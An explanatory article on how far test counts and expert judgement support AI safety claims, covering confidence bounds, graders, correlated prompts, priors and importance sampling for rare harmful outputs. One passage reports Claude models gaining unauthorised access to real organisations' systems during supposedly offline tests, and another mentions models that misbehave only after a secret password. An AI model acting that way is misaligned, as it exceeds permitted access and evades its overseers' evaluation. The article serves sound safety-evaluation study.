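# Statistical and expert-judgement confidence in safety claims about AI models

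## Two meanings of confidence in a claim about model behaviour

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish claims about how safely the models behave. Some of these claims are based on a count. A developer might test its model on AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful help, and report "no harmful output in 520 test prompts". Other claims are opinions, such as "we judge the risk to be very low". In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, determined that for Claude Mythos Preview "the overall risk is very low, but higher than for previous models".

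Both statements express confidence in a model, but they mean different things. The first records that the model was given 520 prompts and that none of its answers counted as harmful under some rule. That result alone doesn't show how the model would answer another prompt, so a claim about the model requires inferring a general rate from the sample. Statistical theory provides a method for doing this and a confidence level, which is how often the method gets the answer right. The second statement is about the future. It contains no sample or calculation, only what a group of people believe after considering the evidence they had.

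### The harm rate

The first statement is about the harm rate, which is the probability that one defined unit of use contains an output that counts as harmful under a stated rule. The unit may be a single response, a conversation, or a whole task performed by an agent (a model that acts through software tools).

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a company research lab, argues that an observed harm rate depends on both the model and how it is tested. The relevant testing choices are how to elicit harmful answers, how to score them, what kind of threat to consider and how to sample. Changing any of these can change the rate even when the model stays the same, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model.

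The choice of unit alone can change what a reported rate means. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an earlier model. Testers ran 328 prompts, and for four of them, about 1.2%, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not report how many such responses there were. If a prompt was flagged when at least one of its five responses was harmful, the rate per response could be anywhere from 4 to 20 in 1,640, or roughly 0.24% to 1.2%. This missing rate matters more to users than the rate per prompt, because responses are what they receive.

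Test results also depend on the model's settings. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and an operator can have it always take the most probable one ("greedy" output) or draw at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small models. With one greedy answer per question, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When the researchers instead drew 10,000 random answers to each question, the share of questions with at least one harmful answer was 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen, so the models no longer looked equally safe. These higher figures count questions, not responses, and one harmful answer in 10,000 is enough for a question to count. Both sets of percentages are correct, but they differ in unit as well as in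 setting.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword the questions without trying to trick the target. They estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would respond harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes less than once in a million tries. For the most dangerous of 25 rewordings, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate was 19%. A harm rate for "questions about spreading xenophobia" therefore depends heavily on which phrasings the testers include.

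A measured rate of harm also depends on the rule for counting an answer as harmful. Angell and colleagues used an automated judge that gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and counted 0.75 or more as harmful; a cut-off of 0.5 would have given equal or higher figures. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of models that run with fewer of their internal "expert" modules active, applied two automated judges to the same answers. One read up to 1,024 tokens (word pieces) of an answer and returned a verdict of safe or unsafe. The other read only 512 and required more than a minimal instance of the requested behaviour to count an answer as harmful, so the first could judge a short or half-hearted answer unsafe while the second judged it safe. Verdicts in neither expected format counted as safe, including one of the first judge's 213,816 verdicts, which consisted of a stray "m" followed by "unsafe".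 One such verdict in 213,816 is negligible when harm is common, but would not be for a claim about harms that occur once in a million responses.

### What a 95% confidence level means

Once the unit, inputs, settings and rule are fixed, a sample can support a statement about the harm rate. This statement is usually an upper confidence bound, which is the highest harm rate compatible with the failures in the sample at a stated confidence level. For 520 prompts with no failures, Kaur gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57%.

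The 95% describes the method that produced the bound. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* gives the statistician Jerzy Neyman's definition: an X% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, in repeated sampling, has an X% probability of containing the true value, whatever that value is. If a large number of teams each drew their own random sample of prompts from the same source and computed a bound in the same way, at least 95% of them would obtain a bound at or above the true harm rate. The rest would obtain a bound that is too low, and they could not tell this from their own data.

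A 95% confidence level describes how often intervals computed this way would contain the true value over very many studies, and only if every assumption behind them were correct. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this model's harm rate is below 0.57%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, explains that an interval already computed contains the true value either 100% of the time or 0% of the time.

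A made-up example shows how much the two readings can differ. Suppose a test laboratory receives only two kinds of model, with harm rates of 0.1% and 1%. The chance of a clean run on 520 prompts is 59.4% for the first kind and about 0.54% for the second. If the two kinds arrive in equal numbers, about 99% of the models with a clean run have a true rate below the 0.57% bound. If only one model in a hundred is of the safer kind, the share falls to about 53%. The test result, the bound and the confidence level are the same in both cases. The shares differ because the safer models were more common before testing in the first case, which the confidence level does not take into account.

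*Bayesian prediction intervals for assessing P-value variability in prospective replication studies* recounts that Neyman first considered calculating the probability that the unknown value lies in a given range. He saw that this required a prior distribution (a statement of how probable each value was before the data came in), and developed confidence intervals to avoid it. He described their use as "behavioral". A scientist who always acts as though the true value lies inside the computed interval will be right in the stated share of cases over the long run. A regulator could adopt the same policy towards 95% upper bounds and be wrong at most about one time in 20, without forming an opinion on any particular model.

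Few people read the figure this way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found misunderstandings in every population studied, including people with long experience and advanced education. *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* attributes the problem partly to the word "confidence", which users assume has its everyday sense. That paper is part of an ongoing dispute with Miller and Ulrich, who defend some of the looser readings but concede that a strict frequentist cannot attach a 95% probability to a single isolated interval.

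### Degrees of belief

Most readers want the figure to be a degree of belief, which is the probability that a person or panel assigns to a claim given all the evidence they have considered. Someone who is 95% confident in this sense believes the claim has a 95% probability of being true. The figure depends on who assigns it. Two engineers can study the same test results, start from different views of how often training goes wrong, and finish at 80% and 99% without either making an arithmetic error. To interpret the figure, a reader has to know whose it is and what that person knew.

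Researchers who work on formal safety arguments mostly use confidence in this second sense. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) follow the safety engineers Bloomfield and Rushby, who treat confidence as the degree of belief in an argument's main claim and hold that probability is the natural way to express it. On their scale, a confidence of 0 means that the argument does not adequately support the claim, but the claim may still be true.

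### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

A second confusion arises because many safety claims are themselves about probabilities. For example, a person may be 60% or 99% confident that the claim "at most one response in 10,000 is harmful" is true, and the one in 10,000 stays the same either way.

Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with the example of a weather forecaster who predicts that tomorrow will be sunny all day. According to the records, the forecaster's past predictions of sun were wrong one time in 20. If past performance is a guide to the future, the forecaster could add "and I am 95% confident in the forecast". The 95% is a property of the forecasting process and the reasons behind the forecast. If the forecast were itself a probability, such as a 70% chance of sun, the forecaster's confidence in it would still be separate from that 70%.

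The analogy makes safety claims look better supported than they are in one respect. A forecaster makes a prediction every day and learns the next day whether it was right, so the 95% comes from counting past results. The developer of an AI model makes a few large claims a year, some of them about catastrophes that nobody has observed, so it has no comparable record to measure its reliability by.

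Separating the two probabilities also shows that, for the same evidence, confidence is lower in a stronger claim. Barrett and colleagues describe two strategies for a developer. It can make a very strong claim, such as "the deployed system poses no cyber risk", and accept lower confidence in the supporting argument. Or it can make a weaker claim, that the probability of damage above a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage, and defend it with more confidence. The same trade-off applies to statistical confidence, where it can be calculated exactly. The 520 clean prompts support "the harm rate is at most 1%" with about 99.5% confidence, "at most 0.1%" with about 41%, and "at most one in 10,000" with about 5%. A claim and its confidence figure are therefore informative only when stated together.

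### Safety cases, system cards and risk reports

Claims of these kinds appear in three sorts of document, one of which is the safety case. A safety case is a developer's explicit, step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and presume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. One of their sample objectives includes a probability in the claim itself, treating the risk as unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. They also want the developer to explain how confident it is that each claim in the argument is true. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where some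 critics say it creates a false sense of assurance. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects safety cases for AI to combine experimental results with conceptual and mathematical arguments, failed attempts to break the safeguards, and evidence about the company itself, so a statistical bound would be only one part of the case.

A system card accompanies a model's release and describes what the model can do and how it performed in tests. It can contain both counts and opinions within a few lines of each other. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, sets out evaluations area by area alongside an overall judgement that alignment risk (the risk from a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) is very low.

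A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risks its models pose and of its measures against them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publish one every three to six months. The first under the policy, the *Risk Report* of February 2026, covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use, and assesses safeguards as well as model properties. Under the policy, the company's own subject experts draft the report, and its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Many premises in these reports are explicitly degrees of belief. For example, one of the main claims in the *Risk Report* of August 2026 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely".

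### Where judgement enters a count, and counts enter a judgement

Statistical confidence also depends on judgement. People choose the prompts, the unit, the rule for harm and the population over which to count, and the choice of population can matter more than all the others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. The company found the first three after scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. This selection left out a set of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth case. The company then widened the scan to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further case as severe.

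Three cases in 141,000 is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The wider population includes much material in which a break-in was hardly possible, so the lower rate is a poor guide to how a model behaves when it has the opportunity. No formula can determine the right denominator, because that depends on the question, which somebody has to settle first.

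Experts often reason from samples. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing increased uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Staff had counted and read records of model behaviour, but no calculation could turn a handful of incidents into a rating of "low", so they weighed the incidents against everything else they knew.

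The two kinds of confidence differ in how the final inference is made. Once people have made their choices, a statistical bound follows from random sampling and a formula, so a hostile critic with the same data and the same choices must also arrive at 0.57%. With expert judgement, a person draws the conclusion, and another person with the same file may draw a different one. A single claim can depend on both. AdvBench is a constructed set of prompts, not a random draw from what users type, and Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no limit on harm under another unless some further assumption connects them. A developer who moves from "no harmful output in 520 test prompts" to "our users will rarely see one" is relying on judgement for that step, not on the formula.

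## Counting harmful outputs in a random sample

The 0.57% bound for 520 clean prompts comes from the binomial model, which also describes repeated tosses of a biased coin. The model treats a safety test as a series of independent trials, each with the same probability p of producing a harmful output. Real tests of AI models often don't meet these conditions, and the bound is then wrong.

### The bound from a clean run

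If a model answers harmfully at a rate of p, the probability that n trials produce no harmful answers is (1 − p)^n. A model with a harm rate of 1% will answer 100 prompts without a harmful answer about 37% of the time, so 100 harmless answers are weak evidence against a rate of 1%. It will answer 299 prompts without a harmful answer only about 5% of the time.

The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a clean run has exactly a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

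upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 520 randomly sampled prompts produces a harmful output, the 95% upper bound on the model's rate of harmful outputs is 0.57%, or one in 174. For 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of eight public test suites that Kaur examined, the bound is 0.14%, or one in 701. If the true rate were above the bound, a sample with no harmful outputs would have less than a 5% chance of occurring, so the method produces a bound that is too low at most one time in 20.

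There is a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore turns the equation into np ≈ 3, and the bound into 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded fellow surgeons of the rule and recommended it for samples of more than 30. Even for a sample of 20, it gives 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or to death. Depending on the series, the data were still compatible with such injuries in 4 out of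 1,000 operations or in 12 out of 100. In one of the reports, the keyhole operation was described as the method of choice, which Eypasch and colleagues thought premature on the basis of a single study.

### Samples that contain failures

A test that finds some harmful outputs needs a more general formula, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The reasoning is the same. For x failures in n trials, the upper bound is the harm rate at which x or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

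sum over k from 0 to x of C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) = 0.05

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. With x = 0, the sum has one term, (1 − p)^n, and the formula reduces to the one for a run with no failures. For larger x, a computer finds the solution. In 520 trials, one failure gives an upper bound of 0.91%, two give 1.21% and five give 2.01%.

The same method also gives a lower bound, and testers who report both bounds usually allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one. For Anthropic's Claude 2, where four of 328 prompts drew a flagged response, Kaur calculates an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. If none of 520 prompts draws a flagged response, the two-sided convention raises the upper bound from 0.57% to 0.71%, so two laboratories with identical data can publish different "95%" figures.

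In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) applied Clopper-Pearson intervals to repeated answers to one fixed prompt. At a moderate randomness setting, the model produced no harmful answers, so the lower bound stayed at zero however many answers they drew. At a higher setting, it produced four, and the interval jumped each time one appeared. The guarantee covers only the prompt and setting tested, and repeating the test for every prompt a user might type is impossible.

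Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson interval "exact" because the share of such intervals that contain the true value never falls below the stated level. This guarantee makes the intervals wider. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that the actual share is often noticeably higher than the stated one, and that many statisticians therefore consider these intervals too conservative. For a safety claim, an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

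The usual textbook alternative, the Wald interval, is the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. With no failures, the observed rate and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero and appears to prove that harm is impossible. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that its coverage is "chaotic" in other cases too, and that the textbook rules for when to trust it are misleading.

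For rare harms, the choice of interval formula may matter less than the precision required. A margin of 0.1 percentage points is good for a rate of 5% but useless for a rate of 0.01%, so *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) measures precision relative to the size of the rate. By that measure, four common intervals, including Wald and Clopper-Pearson, perform somewhat similarly for a given sample size. But the standard is demanding, since estimating a rate of 0.1% to within half its size takes about 15,000 trials by the ordinary large-sample formula.

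### How many trials a claim needs

Solving the clean-run formula for n gives the number of clean trials a developer needs to rule out a harm rate of p at 95% confidence: ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. Ruling out a rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many trials.

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Harmful outputs a day at that rate, with a million queries |
|---|---|---|
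| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 10 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | about 3 million | 1 |

The right-hand column shows why small rates matter for a widely used model. A model that receives a million queries a day and has a harm rate of one in a million would produce one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or 63%. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean trials, or three days of this traffic. A clean run on 520 prompts is compatible with about 5,700 harmful outputs a day.

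These figures are also minimums, because they assume the run has no failures. Suppose a developer has to show a harm rate below 0.1% and plans 2,995 trials with no failures allowed. A model whose true rate is half the limit passes only 22% of the time, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit passes 74%. Allowing one failure would require about 4,740 trials. A zero-failure test rejects many models that meet the limit, which gives developers a reason to retest until they pass.

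Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the rate of one. Kaur considers a claim that a new model has halved a harm rate of 1%. A tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. The chance is 22.6% with AdvBench's 520 prompts and 18.7% with the 400 in HarmBench, another public set. A benchmark can therefore be large enough to show that a model's harm rate is under 1% but much too small to show that the model is safer than its predecessor.

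### What a clean result can prove

Kaur's July 2026 preprint tries to work out how far a clean run should change a reader's mind, which an upper bound does not show. Kaur, the sole author, works at the security firm APIsec and claims no mathematical novelty for the work. The preprint's main figures are correct and easy to recompute from its formulas.

Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model, that its harm rate is some worrying figure H or that it is an acceptable figure L, which Kaur usually sets at half of H. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the rate is H, divided by its probability if the rate is L. For a clean run of n trials it is:

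[(1 − H) / (1 − L)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither hypothesis, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence for the safer one. A reader's odds on H after the test are their odds before it multiplied by the ratio.

If H is 0.1% and L is 0.05%, a model at the higher rate has a 59.4% chance of a clean run on 520 prompts, and one at the lower rate has a 77.1% chance. The ratio is 0.77, so a reader who initially thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher rate only slightly, from 50% to about 44%. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and the same clean run lowers that probability from 50% to about 7%. The evidence is much stronger in the second comparison because a model with a 1% harm rate would very probably have failed at least once.

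The formula can also give the lowest certifiable rate, which is the smallest H that a developer can test for on a fixed budget. If N is the largest number of trials the developer can afford, r is L divided by H, and t is the likelihood ratio the developer wants to reach, then:

lowest certifiable rate ≈ −ln(t) / [N · (1 − r)]

With 100,000 trials, r at one half and a modest target of halving the odds, the result is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that no affordable benchmark can give the required evidence for harms rarer than this, and that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

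The formula is sound, but the limit it gives depends on its inputs. Kaur chose 100,000 trials, and automated testing can run more. Angell and colleagues drew more than three million answers per model, although they used small models and few questions. With ten million independent trials, the limit would fall to about 1.4 in ten million.

The target ratio is also a choice. Kaur derives it from the odds of H before the test and from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad and the starting odds are even, the target is 0.01. Reaching it takes 915 clean trials for an H of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. In the abstract, Kaur calls the boundary "calculable rather than merely a matter of judgment", but someone must first judge the starting odds and how bad each error would be.

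Kaur also asks when a run with no failures is stronger evidence than a run with one failure. The table shows how each result changes the odds that the model has the higher harm rate, for 520 prompts and with L equal to half of H.

| Higher rate H | After a clean run | After exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | divide the odds by 13.7 | divide by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | divide by 3.7 | divide by 1.8 |
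| 0.1% | divide by 1.3 | multiply by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | divide by 1.03 | multiply by 1.95 |
| 0.001% | divide by 1.003 | multiply by 1.99 |

A clean run and a single failure carry equal weight when H is about 0.13%. Below that rate the single failure is stronger evidence, and above it the clean run is. Kaur intends this partly as a defence of clean results. But above about 0.27% a single failure is itself evidence for the safer hypothesis, because a model at the higher rate would probably have failed more than once. The clean run therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when H is between 0.13% and 0.27%. Larger tests lower both figures in proportion to their size.

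For very rare harms, a failure shifts the odds far more than a clean run does. If H is 0.001%, a clean run on 520 prompts barely changes the odds, while one failure nearly doubles them. A failure is even stronger evidence against a claim that the model cannot produce a certain output at all. No number of clean trials can prove such a claim, but one failure disproves it if testers can reproduce the output and have ruled out an error of their own.

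Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to human red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. If a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, about as much as after 4,400 clean benchmark prompts with an H of 0.1%. If a campaign instead succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, even five failures reduce the odds by less than one failure of the first campaign. These success rates are invented, and measuring real ones requires running the campaign against models already known to be unsafe. Kaur found that laboratories almost never report the result. A campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert types, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

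### Correlated prompts

The binomial model requires independent trials, but test prompts are often variants of one another. A benchmark of 520 prompts may consist of 52 basic requests, each worded ten ways. If the AI model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the other nine, so the ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated requests would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. For 52 families of ten prompts with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the effective sample size is about 274 rather than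 520. Using 274 in the clean-run formula raises the bound from 0.57% to 1.09%. If the ten versions always gave the same result, the effective sample size would be 52 and the bound would be 5.6%.

Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the clean-run formula is a rule of thumb. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate differ from one family to another. For the same 52 families and a correlation of 0.1, the model gives a bound of about 0.82%. The rule of thumb was too pessimistic here, but both methods show that the bound of 0.57% was too low.

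Drawing several answers to one prompt also reduces the effective sample size. In one of Claude 2's four flagged cases, the problem appeared in about half of the sampled responses. If responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,640 responses, five to a prompt, would give about as much information as 547 independent ones. More answers per prompt improve the estimate for those prompts but provide little information about untested prompts.

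Unrepresentative prompts are a separate problem, which independence does not solve.

### Graders that miss harm

A test can count as failures only the outputs that a grader recognises as harmful. Nazeri and colleagues assume a "safety oracle" that labels every output as harmful or harmless. It might be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. They treat its labels as correct by definition, so their bounds apply to the rate of outputs that the oracle would flag.

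If a grader catches a share s of harmful outputs, a model with harm rate p produces flagged outputs at a rate of s × p. A run with no flagged outputs puts an upper bound on that product, and dividing by s gives the bound on p. If the bound on s × p is 0.1%, the bound on p is 0.125% for a grader that catches 80% of harmful outputs, 0.2% for one that catches half, and 1% for one that catches a tenth. Running more trials lowers the bound on the rate of flagged outputs but does not improve the grader.

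The share s is itself an estimate. Suppose a developer checks the grader on 50 answers that humans have labelled harmful, and it catches 40. The observed share is 80%, but the 95% lower bound is only about 68%, which raises the 0.1% bound to nearly 0.15%. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined bound is guaranteed to hold with only 90% confidence. It is usually more pessimistic than that guarantee suggests, because combining the bounds this way assumes that both inputs are close to their worst plausible values at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies this compounding pessimism as a shortcoming of the rule of three whenever an analyst combines several probabilities.

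The grader may miss far more harmful answers than the check suggests if the 50 labelled answers are mostly blatant cases and the harm that matters is subtle, such as one wrong step in otherwise good medical advice.

Graders can also flag harmless answers as harmful. A grader that does this for one harmless answer in 1,000 will flag about three in a run of 2,995, even if the model never gives a harmful one. The developer then needs people to read the flagged answers, which is practical because there are few of them. Finding harmful answers that the grader passed would mean reading a large sample of the rest. Developers who check only the flagged answers will therefore correct the false alarms but miss any harmful answers the grader passed, which can make the model look safer than it is.

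### Using the same test twice

The formula (1 − p)^n gives the probability that a model chosen before the test passes it. Developers often use a test to decide which model to release, and this changes the probability.

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with a true harm rate of 0.6%, and runs each on 520 prompts. Any one version has a 4.4% chance of producing no harmful outputs. If the ten results are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one version produces none. The developer releases that version and reports a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, which is false. The chance of reporting a false bound, which should be at most 5%, is therefore 36%. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same prompts, so the true chance would be lower than 36%, though still above 5% unless all the versions behaved identically.

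This error is simple to correct if the developer reports how many versions it tried. If it tried ten, it can calculate each bound at 99.5% confidence instead of 95%, which keeps the chance that any of the ten bounds is false to at most 5%. The bound for a run of 520 prompts with no harmful outputs then rises to 1.01%.

Retraining the model on the test prompts is worse, and adjusting the confidence level can't correct for it. A developer might find six failures among 520 prompts, train the model to refuse those six requests and run the test again. The second run may well be clean, but the model may have learned only to refuse those six requests. At the extreme, a model that has memorised refusals to all 520 prompts passes every time, whatever its harm rate on other prompts, so the result contains no information about p.

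New prompts from the same source solve the problem, as long as the developer has not trained on them or used them to choose between versions. Public benchmarks are hard to protect this way because anyone can train on them, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep test prompts under controlled access.

### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian calculation uses the test data to update a prior distribution over possible harm rates, so its result is a degree of belief. For anyone who accepts the prior, there is a 95% probability that the harm rate is below the calculated 95% limit.

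The simplest prior is uniform and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n clean trials, the 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), or about 3/(n + 1). For 520 prompts this is 0.573%, against 0.574% for the confidence bound. This close agreement justifies reading the confidence bound as a probability only for someone who started from the uniform prior. Hardly anyone would, because it means believing before the test that the model was as likely as not to answer more than half of all prompts harmfully.

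Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that replacing the uniform prior with another supposedly neutral one does not solve this problem. Priors meant to express ignorance give similar answers in most problems, but not after a clean run. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, gives a limit of 0.37% for 520 clean prompts, about a third lower than the limit from the uniform prior. Other priors in the same family can give limits arbitrarily close to zero. Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analysis using one of these priors cannot count as objective, and that analysts should use a prior based on what they know.

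Winkler and colleagues take their main example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent (a substance injected to make scans clearer) causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15%. A new agent has been given to 167 patients without a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, 12 times the old agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues suppose that a doctor initially expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the doctor is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%.

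Much of the difference between 1.8% and 0.11% comes from the prior. Before seeing any patients, the doctor already had a limit of 0.75%, lower than 167 clean cases could establish alone. If the old agent is a good guide to the new one, it is sensible to use what is known about it, and ignoring that makes the new agent look far more dangerous than it probably is. But the low limit is mostly an assumption if the new agent works differently. A developer who bases a prior on its previous model faces the same choice, and the right decision depends on how much has changed between the two models.

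Winkler and colleagues also object to treating an upper bound as a cautious estimate for use in later calculations. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-alarm rate at no more than 0.023%. Using that upper bound as the false-alarm rate gives a probability of under 2% that Casey had the disorder. Using a prior based on medical experts' advice, and the average of the resulting distribution instead of its upper limit, gives 5.3%. The upper bound is not a cautious choice here because a higher false-alarm rate makes a true illness seem less likely.

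The same thing could happen with software that monitors an AI agent for signs of misconduct. If the software raises no false alarms in 13,000 harmless sessions and then raises an alarm, an engineer who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate will be too ready to dismiss that alarm. An upper bound is suitable for checking whether a rate is below a limit. The average of the distribution is better for estimating how many harmful outputs to expect or how seriously to take an alarm, and calculating it requires a prior.

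## Estimating harm rates too low to count directly

Direct sampling usually finds nothing when a harm is very rare. If a model answers harmfully once in a million tries, 10,000 random answers will contain no harmful one 99% of the time. If the rate is one in a billion, they will almost never contain one. In either case, a run with no harmful answers gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.03%, which is valid but doesn't distinguish the two rates. To estimate the one-in-a-million rate with a standard error of a tenth of its size, a tester would need about 100 million samples, enough to expect about 100 harmful answers.

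Wu and Hilton (2024) first set out this problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, calling it "low probability estimation". Researchers had studied it for image classifiers in 2019. Wu and Hilton argue that outputs too rare to appear in testing matter because a model may receive far more inputs in use than in training, and because rare inputs can become common, especially if people search for them. Most methods for estimating such low rates add an assumption that counting does not need.

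### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

A tester who can't get harmful answers from the model of interest, called the target, can draw answers from another model that gives them more often, called the proposal. Both models assign a probability to every possible answer, so the tester can correct for the difference between them. This is importance sampling. For k answers x₁ to xₖ drawn from the proposal:

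estimated harm rate = (1/k) · sum over i of [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ)

Here p(x) is the probability that the target gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the proposal gives it, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. A harmful answer that the proposal gives 1,000 times as often as the target therefore counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer.

In this example with invented numbers, a question has two possible harmful answers, A and B, and the tester draws 100 answers from the proposal.

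| Answer | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Weight, p/q | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 8 in a million | 20% | 0.00004 | 22 |
| Harmful answer B | 2 in a million | 10% | 0.00002 | 9 |
| Refusal | almost 100% | 70% | not needed | 69 |

The estimate is (22 × 0.00004 + 9 × 0.00002) / 100, or 10.6 in a million, compared with a true rate of 10 in a million. A sample of 100 answers from the target itself would contain no harmful answer 99.9% of the time.

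The added assumption is that the proposal gives every harmful answer the target can give, and often enough for the sample to include it. Suppose the target also gives a third harmful answer, C, 90 times in a million, making the true rate 100 in a million. If the proposal never gives C, the estimate settles near 10 in a million however many answers the tester draws. If the proposal gives C once in 100,000 draws, the estimate is correct on average, but 99.9% of samples do not include C. In those samples the estimate is about a tenth of the true rate, and the tester has no way to tell from the sample that it is too low. In the other 0.1%, a single C has a weight of 9 and pushes the estimate to 9%.

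Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on three very small language models. They fed the models strings of random tokens and estimated how often a particular token would be the most likely next one. Their proposal changed the mix of inputs, because the models' outputs were not random. They ran 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates, picked tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

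Another method estimates the rate of a rare output without searching for an example of it. It records the model's internal activations on random inputs, splits each record into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. The 65,536 records yield 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate a rate of one in a billion if the two parts vary independently. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than direct sampling.

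Importance sampling fails, however, when nobody can find an example of the behaviour. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, or scrambled code, of its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero, even though anyone could calculate it easily by treating the codes as random. A model that misbehaves only after receiving a secret password would pose the same problem.

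Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers, using less safe versions of the target model as proposals. They compared the results with harm rates counted directly from 10,000 random answers per question. Among those random answers, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of questions, up from 1.6% under greedy output. Even for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

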